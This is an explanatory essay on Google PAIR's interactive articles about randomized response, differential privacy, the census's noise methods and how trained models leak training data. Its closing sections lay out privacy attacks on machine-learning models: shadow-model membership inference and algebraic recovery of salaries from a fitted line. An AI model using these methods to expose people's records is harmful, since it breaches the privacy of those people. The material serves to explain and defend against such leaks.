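# Google PAIR's interactive articles on randomized response, data leaks from models, and differentially private training

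## The three articles, their readers, and what differential privacy means

Between September 2020 and January 2022, Google's People + AI Research group (PAIR) published three interactive web articles about privacy for readers without technical training. Each contains small simulations that the reader can change. One article explains a survey method for embarrassing questions, another shows how a machine-learning model can reveal its training data, and the third shows how training a model to reveal less can make it less accurate for small groups. All three lead to differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee that limits how much a published result can depend on any one person's data.

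PAIR began in 2017 and is part of Google Research. In *Responsible AI at Google Research*, its leads, Dixon and Terry (2023), describe educational material as one branch of its work, alongside software for inspecting models and research on how people use AI. The group calls its interactive articles AI Explorables. Adam Pearce, a data visualization engineer at PAIR, announced the series on 7 May 2020 in *Go hands-on with interactive AI visualizations* (Pearce, 2020). He complained that findings about why AI systems fail come out in "dense papers filled with formulas", and he aimed the series at people who have never studied AI but still need to ask critical questions about it. The first two pieces dealt with fairness, and he promised more on fairness, interpretability (why a system made a given decision) and privacy.

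The first privacy article, Google PAIR's *How randomized response can help collect sensitive information responsibly* (September 2020), followed four months later. In it, Pearce and his colleague Ellen Jiang ask how researchers can study private matters without exposing respondents. Their example is a plagiarism survey in which a coin flip determines who must answer truthfully. They also wrote Google PAIR's *Why Some Models Leak Data* (December 2020), about how a published salary model can reveal what one employee earns. Pearce alone wrote Google PAIR's *Can a Model Be Differentially Private and Fair?* (January 2022), about whether training that protects individuals reduces accuracy for underrepresented groups. In August 2026 the series index, Google PAIR's *Big ideas in machine learning, simply explained*, still listed all three, though its newest essays are about the inner workings of language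 models.

Specialists helped with all three articles. The credits of each include Miguel Guevara, a Google product manager for privacy, and the two from 2020 also name Hal Abelson, a computer scientist at MIT. The data-leak article also credits the privacy researchers Andreas Terzis and Thomas Steinke. In the article on private training, Pearce thanks Terzis again, along with Abhradeep Thakurta, Brendan McMahan, Nicolas Papernot and Matthew Jagielski. McMahan co-wrote the 2016 paper that brought differentially private training to deep neural networks. Lee (2022) lists Jagielski as a co-author of *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, which describes the kind of attack such training guards against. The credits don't show who checked which parts, but these specialists would have noticed a bad mistake.

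### What differential privacy promises

In 1977 the statistician Tore Dalenius proposed that published statistics should not let anyone learn something about a person that they could not have learned otherwise. No useful release can meet this goal. If a study shows that smoking causes cancer, anyone who knows that a man smokes learns something about his health, whether or not he took part in the study. Differential privacy is a weaker requirement. A release must be hard to tell apart from the one that would have come out if a single person's data had been different. According to *From Statistical Disclosure Control to Fair AI* (2026), the method spread because it replaced perfect privacy with a guarantee that people could meet, though with some loss of usefulness and fairness.

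*Usable Differential Privacy* (2018), a case study of a data-sharing tool called PSI, contains the standard definition. Take two datasets, D and D′, that differ only in one person's data; the usual word for such a pair is neighbors. Let M be an algorithm that uses randomness and turns a dataset into an output, which may be a single number, a table or a whole trained model. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every pair of neighbors and every set O of possible outputs,

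$$\Pr[M(D)\in O]\;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in O]+\delta .$$

ε (epsilon) limits how much the probabilities can differ, and δ (delta) is a small allowance for exceeding that limit. Since the inequality also holds with D and D′ swapped, one person's data can't make any output much more or much less likely. When δ is zero, the ratio between the two probabilities can never exceed e^ε.

| ε | Largest ratio, e^ε | An output with a 1% chance under D′ has, under D, a chance of at most | An even guess about one person can rise to at most |
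|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.105 | 1.1% | 52.5% |
| 1 | 2.718 | 2.7% | 73.1% |
| 10 | 22,026 | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |

The last column assumes an observer who already knows everyone else's data and thinks two values for the remaining person are equally likely. By Bayes' rule, the published output can multiply the odds by at most e^ε, which caps the observer's confidence at e^ε/(1 + e^ε). This cap is barely above 50% at ε = 0.1, but at ε = 10 it is so close to 100% that the guarantee rules out almost nothing. A particular algorithm may still leak far less than its bound permits, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that extra protection.

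Setting both ε and δ to 0 forces the output to ignore the data entirely, so any useful release has to give up some privacy. This privacy loss adds up when an organization publishes several differentially private results about the same people. The simplest rule is to sum the ε values and sum the δ values, so ten releases at ε = 0.1 together carry a guarantee of ε = 1.

Even with ε = 0, the definition allows an algorithm that publishes each person's full record with probability δ, the allowance, and otherwise publishes nothing about them. With a million people and δ at one in a hundred thousand, this algorithm exposes ten people on average, so δ should be much smaller than one divided by the number of people.

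The phrase "differ in one person" has two meanings, and ε values can be compared only when one knows which meaning each uses. *Data & Privacy* (Salguero, 2026), a set of University of Washington lecture slides, compares a world where someone takes part in a study with a world where they stay out. Pearce compares two datasets of the same size in which one data point has changed, and the definition above follows Pearce. Changing a record amounts to removing one and adding another, so when δ = 0, an algorithm that meets the lecture's definition at ε meets Pearce's at 2ε or better.

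A privacy guarantee for each data point is weaker for a person who contributes several. If someone contributes ten photographs to a model trained at ε = 1 per photograph, the guarantee for that person is only ε = 10. Pearce mentions this problem near the end of his article. In Google PAIR's later explorable *How Federated Learning Protects Privacy* (November 2022), Nicole Mitchell and Pearce write that the earlier pieces focused on protecting single examples, and that many real applications need the stronger protection of whole users.

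None of the three articles includes the inequality. The data-leak article describes differential privacy as limiting how much a model can learn from any one data point, which is a fair summary for its audience. The closest any of them comes to defining ε is a footnote in which Pearce writes that it "essentially measures the overlap in two distributions after changing a single data point". His simulation illustrates this overlap well. As the reader adds random noise, the models trained with a red outlier blend into those trained with a blue one, and the more they blend, the more plausibly the person behind that point can deny either color.

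As a definition, though, the footnote is wrong in a few places. The overlap of two distributions is the sum, over all outputs, of the smaller of the two probabilities. If δ = 0, the overlap must be at least 2/(1 + e^ε), which is 95% at ε = 0.1, 54% at ε = 1 and about 0.009% at ε = 10. So a higher ε permits less overlap, and a reader who takes ε as a measure of overlap will get the direction backwards. A large overlap also doesn't guarantee a small ε. Suppose an algorithm prints someone's record one time in a thousand and a blank page otherwise. Its output distributions before and after a change to that record overlap by 99.9%, but no finite ε covers it unless δ is at least 0.001, because each version of the record can be printed from only one of the two datasets. Overlap averages over outputs, whereas ε bounds the worst output for the worst pair of neighboring datasets.

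### Who has taken the articles up

There is little evidence that people use the articles. FlowingData, a blog about statistics and data visualization, pointed its readers to the randomized-response article in September 2020 with one sentence of description and a quotation. The news site Neowin, in *Google releases AI Explorables to make machine learning more accessible and participatory*, and the Indian government's AI portal, IndiaAI, covered the launch of the series, which had no privacy articles at the time. A user of Hugging Face, a platform where people share models and demonstrations, copied the articles there. The copy of the randomized-response article, *anonymization*, had six likes in July 2025.

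Google itself is the most visible user of the articles. Its *隐私权* (the Chinese edition of the privacy page in its responsible-AI guide for developers, last updated in July 2025) links to the articles on randomized response, data leaks and federated learning, but not to the one on privacy and fairness. The page doesn't explain the omission, and the reason may be mundane. Still, a developer who follows those links learns what differential privacy does but misses the finding that it can reduce accuracy most for small groups.

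Searches by title and URL found no course syllabus that assigns the three articles, no academic paper that cites them and no published criticism. Such searches miss a lot, especially course pages behind a login. A teacher can also easily cover the subject without the articles. Salguero's slides, for example, cover randomized response and ε in a single session and do not mention PAIR.

### Whether explanations like these work

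I also found no published study that tested the three privacy articles on readers. The closest is *Thinking Like a Scientist* (2025), which examines whether interactive articles improve AI literacy, whether gains on one topic carry over to others, and how readers behave as they use the articles. It concludes that the format has potential, but its example is a different PAIR explorable, *Datasets Have Worldviews*, so the conclusion can be applied to the privacy articles only by analogy.

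The evidence on interactive teaching in general tends to be favorable, with some exceptions. *Evaluating Interactivity* (2026) summarizes earlier work in science and engineering education in which learners gained more from working with a dynamic model than from reading static material. In *Transformer Explainer* (2024), non-experts who used the tool did better on a quiz and rated their own understanding higher. In *Diffusion Explainer* (2023), 44 of 56 participants preferred the interactive tool to a blog post, though their preference doesn't show that they learned more from it. In *exploRNN* (2020), however, learners remembered terms better after reading a text than after an interactive lesson on recurrent neural networks. The researchers suspected that step-by-step interaction might give people an illusion of knowing.

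The study closest to PAIR's subject and audience is about fairness. In *Exploring Visualization for Fairness in AI Education*, Yan, Zhou and colleagues taught 413 business-school students one measure, disparate impact, which compares how often a model gives a good outcome to each of two groups. They randomly assigned the students to one of three versions of the lesson, and later excluded 31 with a computer-science major or minor from the analysis. Among the remaining 382 students, 134 read text with simple images, 126 saw a static visualization, and 122 used an interactive one in which they could change the numbers and see how the measure changed. Before the lesson, the students answered about 17% of the test questions correctly.

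Both visual versions helped students recall the material, with gains on the repeated test questions roughly 13 percentage points larger than the text group's. Gains were similar for the static and interactive versions. On harder questions, meant to test comprehension, the three groups scored about the same, and none did well. According to the server logs, only 16 of the 122 students with the interactive version changed anything, so that group mostly read a static page and the experiment provides almost no evidence about the effect of interaction. Seven of the 16 wrote that the interaction had helped them, but these students had chosen to interact and were not a random sample.

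Yan and colleagues' results suggest that a PAIR article can work like an illustrated essay for a reader who never presses "Flip coins", helping them remember a concept without helping them reason with it. That is a concern for a series built on sliders and buttons, but the comparison is loose. The students in the study were working unsupervised for course credit, while most readers of an interactive article presumably arrive because they are curious.

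In *Models Matter* (2025), Smart, Nanayakkara and colleagues studied how to explain differential privacy so that people understand who can still see their data. That depends on where the noise is added. In the local model, each person's answer is randomized before it leaves them, so the organization never holds the true answer. In the central model, the organization keeps the true data and randomizes only what it publishes. A hacker, a court order or a curious employee can therefore expose someone's medical history only under the central model.

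The researchers first interviewed 24 people, showing eight of them metaphors, eight diagrams, and eight labels modeled on food nutrition labels. Five of the eight people who saw diagrams called them confusing. Two of the four who saw a diagram of the central model said its "privacy barrier" would stop hackers, though the diagram put the hackers on the same side of it as the data. The team dropped the diagrams and surveyed 698 people, testing combinations of labels, metaphors and short descriptions of how the method works against a baseline explanation from earlier research.

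Each respondent answered five true-or-false questions about who could get at the data. Every version with a label raised scores, by 0.95 to 1.26 correct answers over the baseline, while none of the text-only versions did. People scored 1.17 answers lower on the local model than on the central one. Only the version combining a description of the process with a metaphor made people feel surer of their understanding, but it did not change their scores. Smart and colleagues acknowledge that the labels listed the same risks the questions asked about, but argue that this is not a serious flaw if people need to know those risks before handing over data.

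Neither Smart and colleagues nor Yan and colleagues tested PAIR's articles, but the privacy study by Smart and colleagues is still relevant. It found that knowing how a protection works does not tell people what it protects them from, and the coin flips, clipping and noise in PAIR's articles are all parts of how the protection works. Many respondents did ask about this, however, and a label combined with a description of the process raised trust, so PAIR chose a subject that people want explained. The three articles contain little about who holds the raw data. In the randomized-response article, Pearce and Jiang move directly from a survey in which only the students know their true answers to the 2020 census, which they present as a more flexible use of the same idea. The Census Bureau uses the central model and holds everyone's true answers, which a reader would have no reason to suspect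 after the survey example.

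## How coin flips protect answers to a sensitive survey

Pearce and Jiang set their Google PAIR article at a small college where every student has answered a survey about plagiarism. The survey omits names but records age and home state, since an analyst might want to know why so many first-years from New Hampshire plagiarize. Only one respondent is a 19-year-old from Vermont, so anyone with a second student database can identify that student and learn that they admitted to plagiarizing. If the students also reported the season of their birth, the same method would identify about a sixth of them. The data are made up, so that fraction applies only to this imaginary college.

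To show that the danger is real, the two write that birthday, gender and zip code together uniquely identify 83% of people in the United States. They probably mistook an average chance of re-identification for the share of people who are unique. In the Google PAIR source code, the claim links to an Imperial College London tool that estimates a person's risk of re-identification. One commenter on Slashdot's *You're Very Easy To Track Down* pasted in a result that appears to come from this tool, with 53% for the commenter and an average 83% chance of correct re-identification for other people. A comment thread is weak evidence, but the number is the same. To see how the two measures differ, suppose that two people in a group of four are unique and the other two share a birthday, gender and zip code. Only 50% of the group are unique, but the average chance of re-identification is 75%, because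 a guess between the two who match is right half the time.

Published estimates of how many people have a unique combination of gender, zip code and birth date start with the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney. Her paper *Simple Demographics Often Identify People Uniquely* (2000) gives the example of a voter list of 54,805 people. Two genders, five zip codes and a century of birth dates make 365,000 possible combinations, so most voters have a unique one. For the whole country, Data Privacy Lab's *Identifiability Project* reports her result as 87%, or 216 million of 248 million people. The share falls to 53% if the zip code is replaced by the town, and to 18% if it is replaced by the county. Golle's *Revisiting the Uniqueness of Simple Demographics in the US Population* repeated the calculation with 2000 census data and got 63%. Hayes (2014) also gets 87% with simple arithmetic, assuming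 each zip code holds 5,000 men and 5,000 women with evenly spread birth dates, but warns that real people cluster by age and place, which makes them harder to single out.

By Golle's figure, the article overstates the share by 20 percentage points. Its warning still holds, because 63% is most of the country and real datasets contain far more than three facts about each person. Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye (2019), in *Estimating the success of re-identifications in incomplete datasets using generative models*, calculate that 15 demographic attributes would be enough to correctly re-identify 99.98% of Americans.

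### The algebra the article skips

With Pearce and Jiang's remedy, the student from Vermont can still be identified, but that student's answer is no longer reliable. Each student flips a coin in private. Those who get heads report plagiarism whether or not they plagiarized, and those who get tails tell the truth. A student who reported plagiarism can always say the coin came up heads.

The article gives the rule for undoing the noise, which is to double the reported non-plagiarism rate, without deriving it. Let π be the true share of plagiarists. A student answers "no" only if two things happen: the student has not plagiarized, which has probability 1 − π, and the coin lands tails, which has probability ½. So

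$$\Pr[\text{no}]=\frac{1-\pi}{2},\qquad\text{and the estimate is}\qquad \hat\pi = 1-2s,$$

where s is the share of "no" answers in the survey. With 200 students and a true rate of 30%, about 70 should answer "no". That makes s = 0.35 and gives back the right 30%. But coins are not so tidy. If 77 students answer "no", the estimate drops to 23%.

The typical size of this error, the standard error, is

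$$\mathrm{SE}=2\sqrt{\frac{q(1-q)}{n}},\qquad q=\frac{1-\pi}{2},$$

which comes to 6.7 percentage points for 200 students. In about 95% of such surveys the estimate would fall somewhere between 17% and 43%. A direct survey with truthful answers would have a standard error of 3.2 points. Both figures treat the 200 as a random sample from some larger population. If they are the entire college, as in the article, a truthful direct survey has no error at all, and the coins alone contribute 5.9 points.

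In exchange, a student who reports plagiarism is guilty with probability

$$\frac{0.3}{0.3+0.7\times 0.5}\approx 46\%.$$

Before the survey, an outsider would have guessed a 30% chance that a given student had plagiarized. After a truthful direct survey, the outsider would be certain whether the student had. The protection from coin flips depends on how common plagiarism is. If only 2% of students had plagiarized, just 4% of those who answered "yes" would be guilty, because nearly all the "yes" answers would come from the coin, as the blog Educated Guesswork points out about the same design.

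The article includes a slider that makes heads rarer. When only one flip in ten lands heads, 90% of non-plagiarists answer "no", so the multiplier changes. The standard error shrinks to 3.8 points, but someone who answers "yes" has plagiarized with probability 81%. Pearce and Jiang correctly describe this tradeoff between accuracy and privacy.

### What a "no" gives away

Their design protects only one of the two answers. A plagiarist says "yes" on heads because of the rule and "yes" on tails because it is true, so every "no" comes from a student who has not plagiarized. Few students would mind revealing that. But for a question where either answer could cause trouble, such as which of two candidates someone voted for, half the respondents could lose their protection entirely. Repeating the survey also weakens the protection. If the college asks five times, with fresh flips each time, a plagiarist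 always says "yes", while an innocent student has only a 1 in 32 chance of saying "yes" all five times. A student with five "yes" answers then has a 93% probability of being guilty.

Because of this one-sidedness, the coin game that introduces readers to differential privacy does not meet the standard definition of it. A non-plagiarist says "no" half the time, while a plagiarist never does. No finite ε can satisfy the definition with these probabilities when δ = 0, and δ would have to be at least one half, which is too large to give worthwhile protection.

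A second coin flip fixes this. *Practical Math Preview Collect Sensitive Survey Responses Privately* (Kun, 2022) describes a version in which students who flip heads tell the truth, and those who flip tails flip again and answer "yes" on heads and "no" on tails. A plagiarist then says "yes" three times in four and a non-plagiarist one time in four. Either answer is at most three times as likely from one kind of student as from the other, so ε = ln 3, or about 1.1. About a quarter of all answers are random "yes" answers, so the estimator derived in *How to Ask an Embarrassing Question* (Bogomolny) subtracts 1/4 from the share of "yes" answers and doubles the result to get the share of plagiarists.

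| 200 students, 30% plagiarists | Truthful direct survey | PAIR's one coin | Two coins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that a plagiarist says "yes" | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| Chance that a non-plagiarist says "yes" | 0% | 50% | 25% |
| Chance of guilt after a "yes" | 100% | 46% | 56% |
| Chance of guilt after a "no" | 0% | 0% | 12.5% |
| Standard error, in percentage points | 3.2 | 6.7 | 6.9 |
| ε with δ = 0 | none finite | none finite | 1.1 |

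The second coin barely reduces accuracy, but it makes a "yes" somewhat more incriminating. A student who says "yes" now has a 56% chance of being a plagiarist, compared with 46% in PAIR's version, because fewer innocent students say "yes". A plagiarist who cares only about how incriminating a "yes" is might reasonably prefer PAIR's version, even though it has no finite ε.

### Warner's spinner

The method dates from 1965, and its inventor, the economist Stanley Warner, used no coins. As Warner, in *Randomized Response*, describes it, each person belongs to group A or group B and receives a spinner that points to A with probability p and to B otherwise. The person spins it out of the interviewer's sight and says only whether it points to the right group. The interviewer hears a "yes" or a "no" without knowing which group it refers to. If λ is the share of "yes" answers, then

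$$\hat\pi=\frac{\lambda-(1-p)}{2p-1},\qquad \operatorname{Var}(\hat\pi)=\frac{\pi(1-\pi)}{n}+\frac{p(1-p)}{(2p-1)^2\,n}.$$

The first term of the variance is the ordinary sampling error of a truthful survey, and the second is the error the spinner adds. At p = 1 the spinner adds no error and gives no privacy. As p approaches ½ the added error grows without limit, and at ½ the answers carry no information. For p above ½, the ratio between the two chances of a given answer is p/(1 − p), so ε = ln(p/(1 − p)). At p = ¾ the probabilities are the same as in the two-coin version, and ε is again ln 3. (OpenDP's *Randomized Response Surveys* has a formula with ε/2 where this one has ε, which gives more privacy and more noise than the definition here requires.) Warner calculated that with p = ¾ and an evenly split population, a survey needs about 400 people to match the precision of 100 truthful direct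 answers.

Warner argued for accepting the extra random error because people do not answer direct questions truthfully. He compared the two methods for 1,000 respondents, assuming 60% of the population belongs to group A, using the mean square error, which counts both random error and bias. If one in ten members of group A lies when asked directly, a spinner with p = 0.7 gives 40% of the direct survey's error, while one with p = 0.6 gives 162%. If lies by members and non-members cancel out, the direct survey always has the smaller error.

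By the same comparison, a direct survey of the 200 students would be about as accurate as the coin-flip survey if one plagiarist in five lied. If fewer lied, the college would get a better estimate by asking directly.

### More respondents, and whether they follow the rules

Pearce and Jiang call it "surprising" that a larger survey can escape the tradeoff between accuracy and privacy. With 20,000 students, the standard error falls to about 0.7 points, and each student's protection stays the same. But making the estimate ten times as precise takes a hundred times as many students. The coin survey needs about 870 students to match the precision of a truthful direct survey of 200. Comparisons between groups are harder still. An age group of 20 students has a standard error of 21 points, so a survey of one small college would not show the pattern among first-years from New Hampshire, which was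 the reason for collecting ages and states.

Surveying more students also can't correct for those who ignore the coin. An innocent student who flips heads has to admit to plagiarism, and some will refuse. Suppose one in ten of the students who should say "yes" says "no" instead. The estimate then falls from 30% to 17% at any sample size, and with 20,000 respondents it would look very precise. If one in ten plagiarists lied in a direct survey, the estimate would be 27%.

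Warner called cooperation "primarily an empirical question" and assumed it in his tables. The later evidence is mixed. Gerty Lensvelt-Mulders and colleagues (2005), in *Meta-Analysis of Randomized Response Research*, pooled six studies in which researchers knew each respondent's true answer. On average, 38% of answers were wrong under randomized response, against 49% under other methods. Leslie John and colleagues (2018), in *When and Why Randomized Response Techniques (Fail to) Elicit the Truth*, ran nine experiments and often got lower estimates than from direct questions. Some estimates were negative, which in PAIR's design happens when more than half the respondents say "no". They attribute the low estimates to people's fear that an innocent answer will look like an admission, and a forced "yes" seems likely to provoke that fear.

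Some researchers don't use a coin. DRZE's *Randomized response* describes a doping survey in which participants whose mothers had birthdays from January to April had to say "yes", and the researchers used known birth statistics to correct for the extra "yes" answers. Without a coin, participants can't secretly flip again. But a mother's birthday, unlike a coin flip, is on record somewhere. An investigator who found it could tell which "yes" answers were real, using the same kind of cross-referencing that exposed the student from Vermont.

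### Who adds the noise

All these surveys use the local model, which adds noise to every answer. In the central model, a trusted collector adds noise only once, to the total, so the result is far more accurate. Changing one student's answer changes the number of plagiarists by at most one, so the collector can reach ε = ln 3 with random noise of about 1.3 students (drawn from a Laplace distribution, a standard choice). With 200 students, that is 0.6 percentage points, compared with 6.1 points for the two-coin version, which is nearly ten times as much. With 20,000 students, the two-coin version has about 95 times as much noise as the central model.

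The gap widens because each of the 20,000 students adds noise by flipping coins, while the collector adds the same small amount of noise to a total of any size. A trusted organization therefore has a strong reason to collect true answers, but the students then have to accept that someone holds them.

### The 2020 census

Pearce and Jiang contrast randomized response with the "more flexible" method of the 2020 census. The contrast is a little off, because the two-coin version of randomized response is itself differentially private, but they were right about the census. The Census Bureau had announced its plan in December 2018, and it used the central model of differential privacy. Federal law forbids the Bureau to publish data that would identify a respondent, and it had deliberately distorted data before. Dwork (2026), in *An American privacy emergency*, a post by one of the inventors of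 differential privacy with many co-signers, notes that the Bureau had swapped records since 1990 and used differential privacy for commuting data since 2008.

The Bureau added no noise to each state's total population, so the method could not affect how many House seats a state received. The noise could matter for smaller areas, since an error of five people is trivial in a city of 100,000 but is 10% of a block of 50. The Bureau also adjusted the noisy figures afterward so that no count was negative and the parts added up, which can introduce bias. It chose ε = 17.14 for the data on people in its redistricting file, and at that value the worst-case guarantee permits a ratio of about 28 million. That ε was split across many tables at several geographic levels, so each figure received much more noise than the total suggests. Still, critics could fairly ask how much privacy the noise provided.

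Researchers disagreed about how the method would affect redistricting while the Bureau was adjusting it. Christopher Kenny and colleagues (2021), in *The Use of Differential Privacy for Census Data and Its Impact on Redistricting*, found that a test version undercounted precincts with a mix of races or parties, and that it would probably break the rule that districts have equal populations. Aloni Cohen and colleagues (2021), in *Census TopDown*, studied reconstructed Texas data and found that mapmakers could still draw acceptably balanced districts and detect racially polarized voting. Part of the disagreement is legal, because any noise is too much if the law demands districts that are equal almost to the person. The census itself misses people by much larger margins, and its follow-up survey suggested that it undercounted Florida by about 3.5%.

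That undercount led two Republican groups in Florida and their presidents to sue in September 2025, and Representative Byron Donalds joined them in November. They claimed that the state had been deprived of two seats by differential privacy and by the Bureau's practice of estimating head counts for dormitories and nursing homes that had not reported any. In their complaint, they repeated critics' claims that the noise undercounts rural areas and overcounts cities. In its *Opinion & Order* (2026) of 3 February, the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida dismissed the case because the plaintiffs had missed a four-year deadline, by about a month at the most generous reading. The judges did not decide whether either method had caused any harm. The plaintiffs filed again, this time against the Bureau's statistical estimates of missing people, and in a second *Opinion & Order* (2026)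 of 7 July the court dismissed the case for lack of standing and for lateness. They appealed, and the Supreme Court's docket for *University of South Florida College Republicans v. Lutnick* (2026) shows that the justices were to consider the case at their conference of 13 November. The Department of Justice's *Motion of the Federal Appellees to Affirm* lists only standing and timeliness as the questions, so the appeal is unlikely to settle anything about differential privacy.

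By then the Commerce Department had settled the matter by other means. Under its order *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026), in force since 4 June, the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis may no longer add noise to any statistical product. They must prefer "coarsening", which means rounding, grouping or publishing ranges, and may withhold figures only as a last resort. The Census Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026) explains that the ban also covers record swapping and synthetic data but leaves the published 2020 figures alone. It says the ban is meant to answer concerns that noise had made statistics less accurate and less trustworthy.

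Dwork and her co-signers call the order political. They quote an organization founded by the White House budget director, Russell Vought, which objected that differential privacy would make it impossible to ascertain individuals' citizenship status from the census. They also argue that coarsening data does not keep it confidential. In their example, a county has two towns, each with one brewery and one bottling company. Employment totals by town and by trade do not identify any single business. But if a combined total is also published for the two publicly owned firms, one town's brewery and the other town's bottler, a reader can use simple algebra to work out how many people each of the four businesses employs. If the towns employ 17 and 28 people, bottling employs 13 and the publicly owned pair employs 20, the first town's brewery must employ (17 − 13 + 20)/2 = 12.

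Coarse figures aren't necessarily more accurate, either. APDU, an association of data users, maintains in *Explaining Department Administrative Order "Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products"* (2026) that newer methods often beat rounding. This holds for a single count, where rounding to the nearest ten produces a typical error of about 2.9 and central noise at ε = 1 produces about 1.4. The advantage shrinks as an agency publishes more counts from the same people, because the counts share a privacy budget. APDU adds that even critics of the 2020 method worry about losing data on neighborhoods and rural communities, whose figures they had wanted to protect from noise.

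The practical effects are still uncertain. APDU reports that the one-year figures from the American Community Survey, the Bureau's main yearly household survey, are delayed indefinitely. *Accuracy, Access, and Confidentiality* (Hart, 2026) reports that the Bureau's leaders said in August that they are not discontinuing any product. The Bureau plans to release trial data for the 2030 census in mid-2027, which will give outsiders their first chance to measure how much local detail remains without noise.

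## How a trained model reveals the data behind it

Like a census table, a trained model is calculated from people's records, and publishing it can expose those people even if the records stay private. In the Google PAIR article on data leaks, Pearce and Jiang introduce the problem with a soccer field. Their model learns from the positions of the 22 players and predicts which team would reach a loose ball first at each spot on the field. Colors on the field show the predictions. The players then disappear, and the reader has to use the remaining colors to guess where the yellow team's goalkeeper is standing.

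It isn't hard to infer the players' positions from the border between the two colors. If all the players ran equally fast, that border would lie halfway between the nearest opponents, so every stretch of it would reveal something about two players' positions.

Pearce and Jiang then relabel the same numbers as the salaries of 22 employees. To check whether a company pays men and women fairly, an imaginary union builds and publishes a salary model that accounts for years of experience. The scenario is realistic, and the Google PAIR source code links to a pay study that the Post Guild published in 2019. The imaginary union never releases anyone's salary, but a reader can easily work out what the newest man earns, and someone who looked up start dates on LinkedIn could recover almost everyone's pay.

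### Patches and lines

The leaky model makes a separate prediction for each of its hundreds of square patches. With only 22 people in the data, most predictions depend on one or two nearby people rather than an average over many. The model therefore memorizes details of single examples in addition to learning the general pattern.

Pearce and Jiang fix this by replacing the patches with two straight lines. Each line has a slope and a height, so the union now publishes only four numbers. Countless sets of 22 salaries would produce the same four numbers, so an outsider can't tell from the lines alone which set is real.

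A colleague may know more than an outsider, though. Suppose the union fits the men's line by least squares, the usual method, which minimizes the sum of the squared errors. Anyone who knows the men's tenures can then use the line to calculate the men's exact total pay and the sum of each man's pay multiplied by his tenure. These totals give two equations, so a colleague who knows all but two of the salaries can solve for both, provided the two men have different tenures and the union publishes enough decimal places.

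### Why the new hire is exposed

Pearce and Jiang point out that a line can leak without any such help. In their company almost all the men started several years ago, and the slope of the men's line depends heavily on the one who has just arrived. They let the reader see this by changing his salary, but leave out the formula. Statisticians call the quantity leverage:

$$h=\frac{1}{n}+\frac{(x-\bar x)^2}{\sum_i (x_i-\bar x)^2}$$

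Here n is the number of men, x is this man's tenure, and x̄ is the average tenure. If his pay rises by a dollar, the line at his tenure rises by h dollars.

In a group of ten men, nine have tenures of 8, 8, 8, 9, 9, 9, 10, 10 and 10 years, and the tenth, a newcomer, has 1 year. The average is 8.2 years, and the squared differences from it add up to 63.6. The newcomer's leverage is 1/10 + 51.84/63.6, or about 0.92, so raising his pay by $10,000 lifts the fitted line at his tenure by about $9,200. A man with 9 years has a leverage of 1/10 + 0.64/63.6, or about 0.11, so the same raise lifts the line at his tenure by about $1,100.

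Leverage also determines how accurately an outsider can estimate a man's salary from the line. Suppose the newcomer earns $30,000 less than a line fitted to only the other nine men would predict. Once the union includes him in the fit, the line misses his actual salary by only 8.5% of that gap, or about $2,500. For a man with 9 years and the same gap, it would miss by about $26,700.

The formula doesn't use salaries, so the union could work out who is exposed before publishing anything, as could an outsider with a list of start dates. Having a similar colleague greatly reduces a person's leverage. For example, a second man with 1 year of tenure would cut the newcomer's leverage to 0.48.

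### Four different attacks

After the salary example, Pearce and Jiang turn to real models that have leaked genetic markers, credit card numbers and faces. The attacker starts with different information and learns something different in each case, though Pearce and Jiang present them all as further examples of the same problem.

| Attack | What the attacker starts with | What the attacker learns | Where it appears in the article |
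|---|---|---|---|
| Inferring a training value | The model and public facts, such as a start date | A value used in training, such as a salary | The soccer and salary simulations |
| Model inversion | The model and a person's name or a few facts about them | A hidden feature, or a typical example of a class | Genetic markers and faces |
| Extraction | The model and perhaps the words around a secret | Text the model has memorized | Credit card numbers |
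| Membership inference | The model and a complete record | Whether the record was in the training data | A link to a testing tool |

The simulations demonstrate only the attack in the top row. The term "membership inference" appears in the tool's web address but not in the text. That is a pity, because this attack has become a standard way to test models for leaks, and it is the one that differential privacy most directly limits.

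### Membership inference

An attacker who already has a person's record can still learn something new by finding out whether a model was trained on it. If a hospital trains a model on patients with a particular disease, learning that a neighbor's record was in the training data reveals that the neighbor has the disease.

This can work because an attacker who knows the newcomer's salary can check how closely the line passes to it. The line misses his salary by $2,500 with him in the data and by $30,000 without him. For the man with 9 years, it misses by $26,700 and $30,000, a much harder difference to notice.

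With a complicated model, the attacker doesn't know how large an error to expect. Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016), in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, solved this by building imitations of the target model, which they called shadow models. They trained these on data similar to the target's, using the same commercial service where possible. Because they chose the training data, they knew which records each shadow model had used. They collected the shadow models' predictions for those records and for others, and trained a separate attack model to tell the two groups apart. Then they ran the attack model on the target's predictions.

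The test used equal numbers of members and non-members, so guessing would be right half the time. Against models trained on 10,000 shopping records, the attack's median accuracy was 94% for Google's service and 74% for Amazon's. Other models revealed almost nothing about which records were in their training data. The table shows some results for models trained with Google's service. Precision is the share of records flagged as members that were members.

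| What the model predicts | Accuracy on training records | Accuracy on new records | Attack precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether someone earns over $50,000 | 84.8% | 84.2% | 50.3% |
| Shopping style, 2 types | 99.9% | 98.4% | 50.5% |
| Shopping style, 10 types | 99.9% | 86.6% | 55.0% |
| Shopping style, 100 types | 99.9% | 65.9% | 93.5% |
| Hospital procedure, 100 types | 66.8% | 51.7% | 65.7% |

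The attack worked best where the model was much more accurate on its training records than on new ones, which is the usual sign of overfitting. Shokri and colleagues found that overfitting did not fully explain the leaks, because one of the Amazon models was more overfitted than Google's and still leaked less. The number of categories also mattered, since a model that sorts shoppers into 100 types has to learn finer details about them.

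Reducing overfitting can make a model more accurate and less likely to leak its training data. When the team penalized large parameters while training its own shopping model, accuracy on new records rose from 66% to 72%, and the attack's accuracy fell from 92% to 77%. A stronger penalty reduced the attack's accuracy to 53%, close to guessing, but the model's accuracy dropped to 63%. Returning only the model's top answer, without its confidence, still left the attack 66% accurate.

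Unusual records are generally easier to detect. In the shopping data, the attack tended to be more precise for categories with fewer training records, for much the same reason that the lone newcomer had so much influence. The exception is attackers who have no similar data and must generate it by querying the target model. Their precision fell below 10% on a few rare categories because the target had seen too few examples to guide them.

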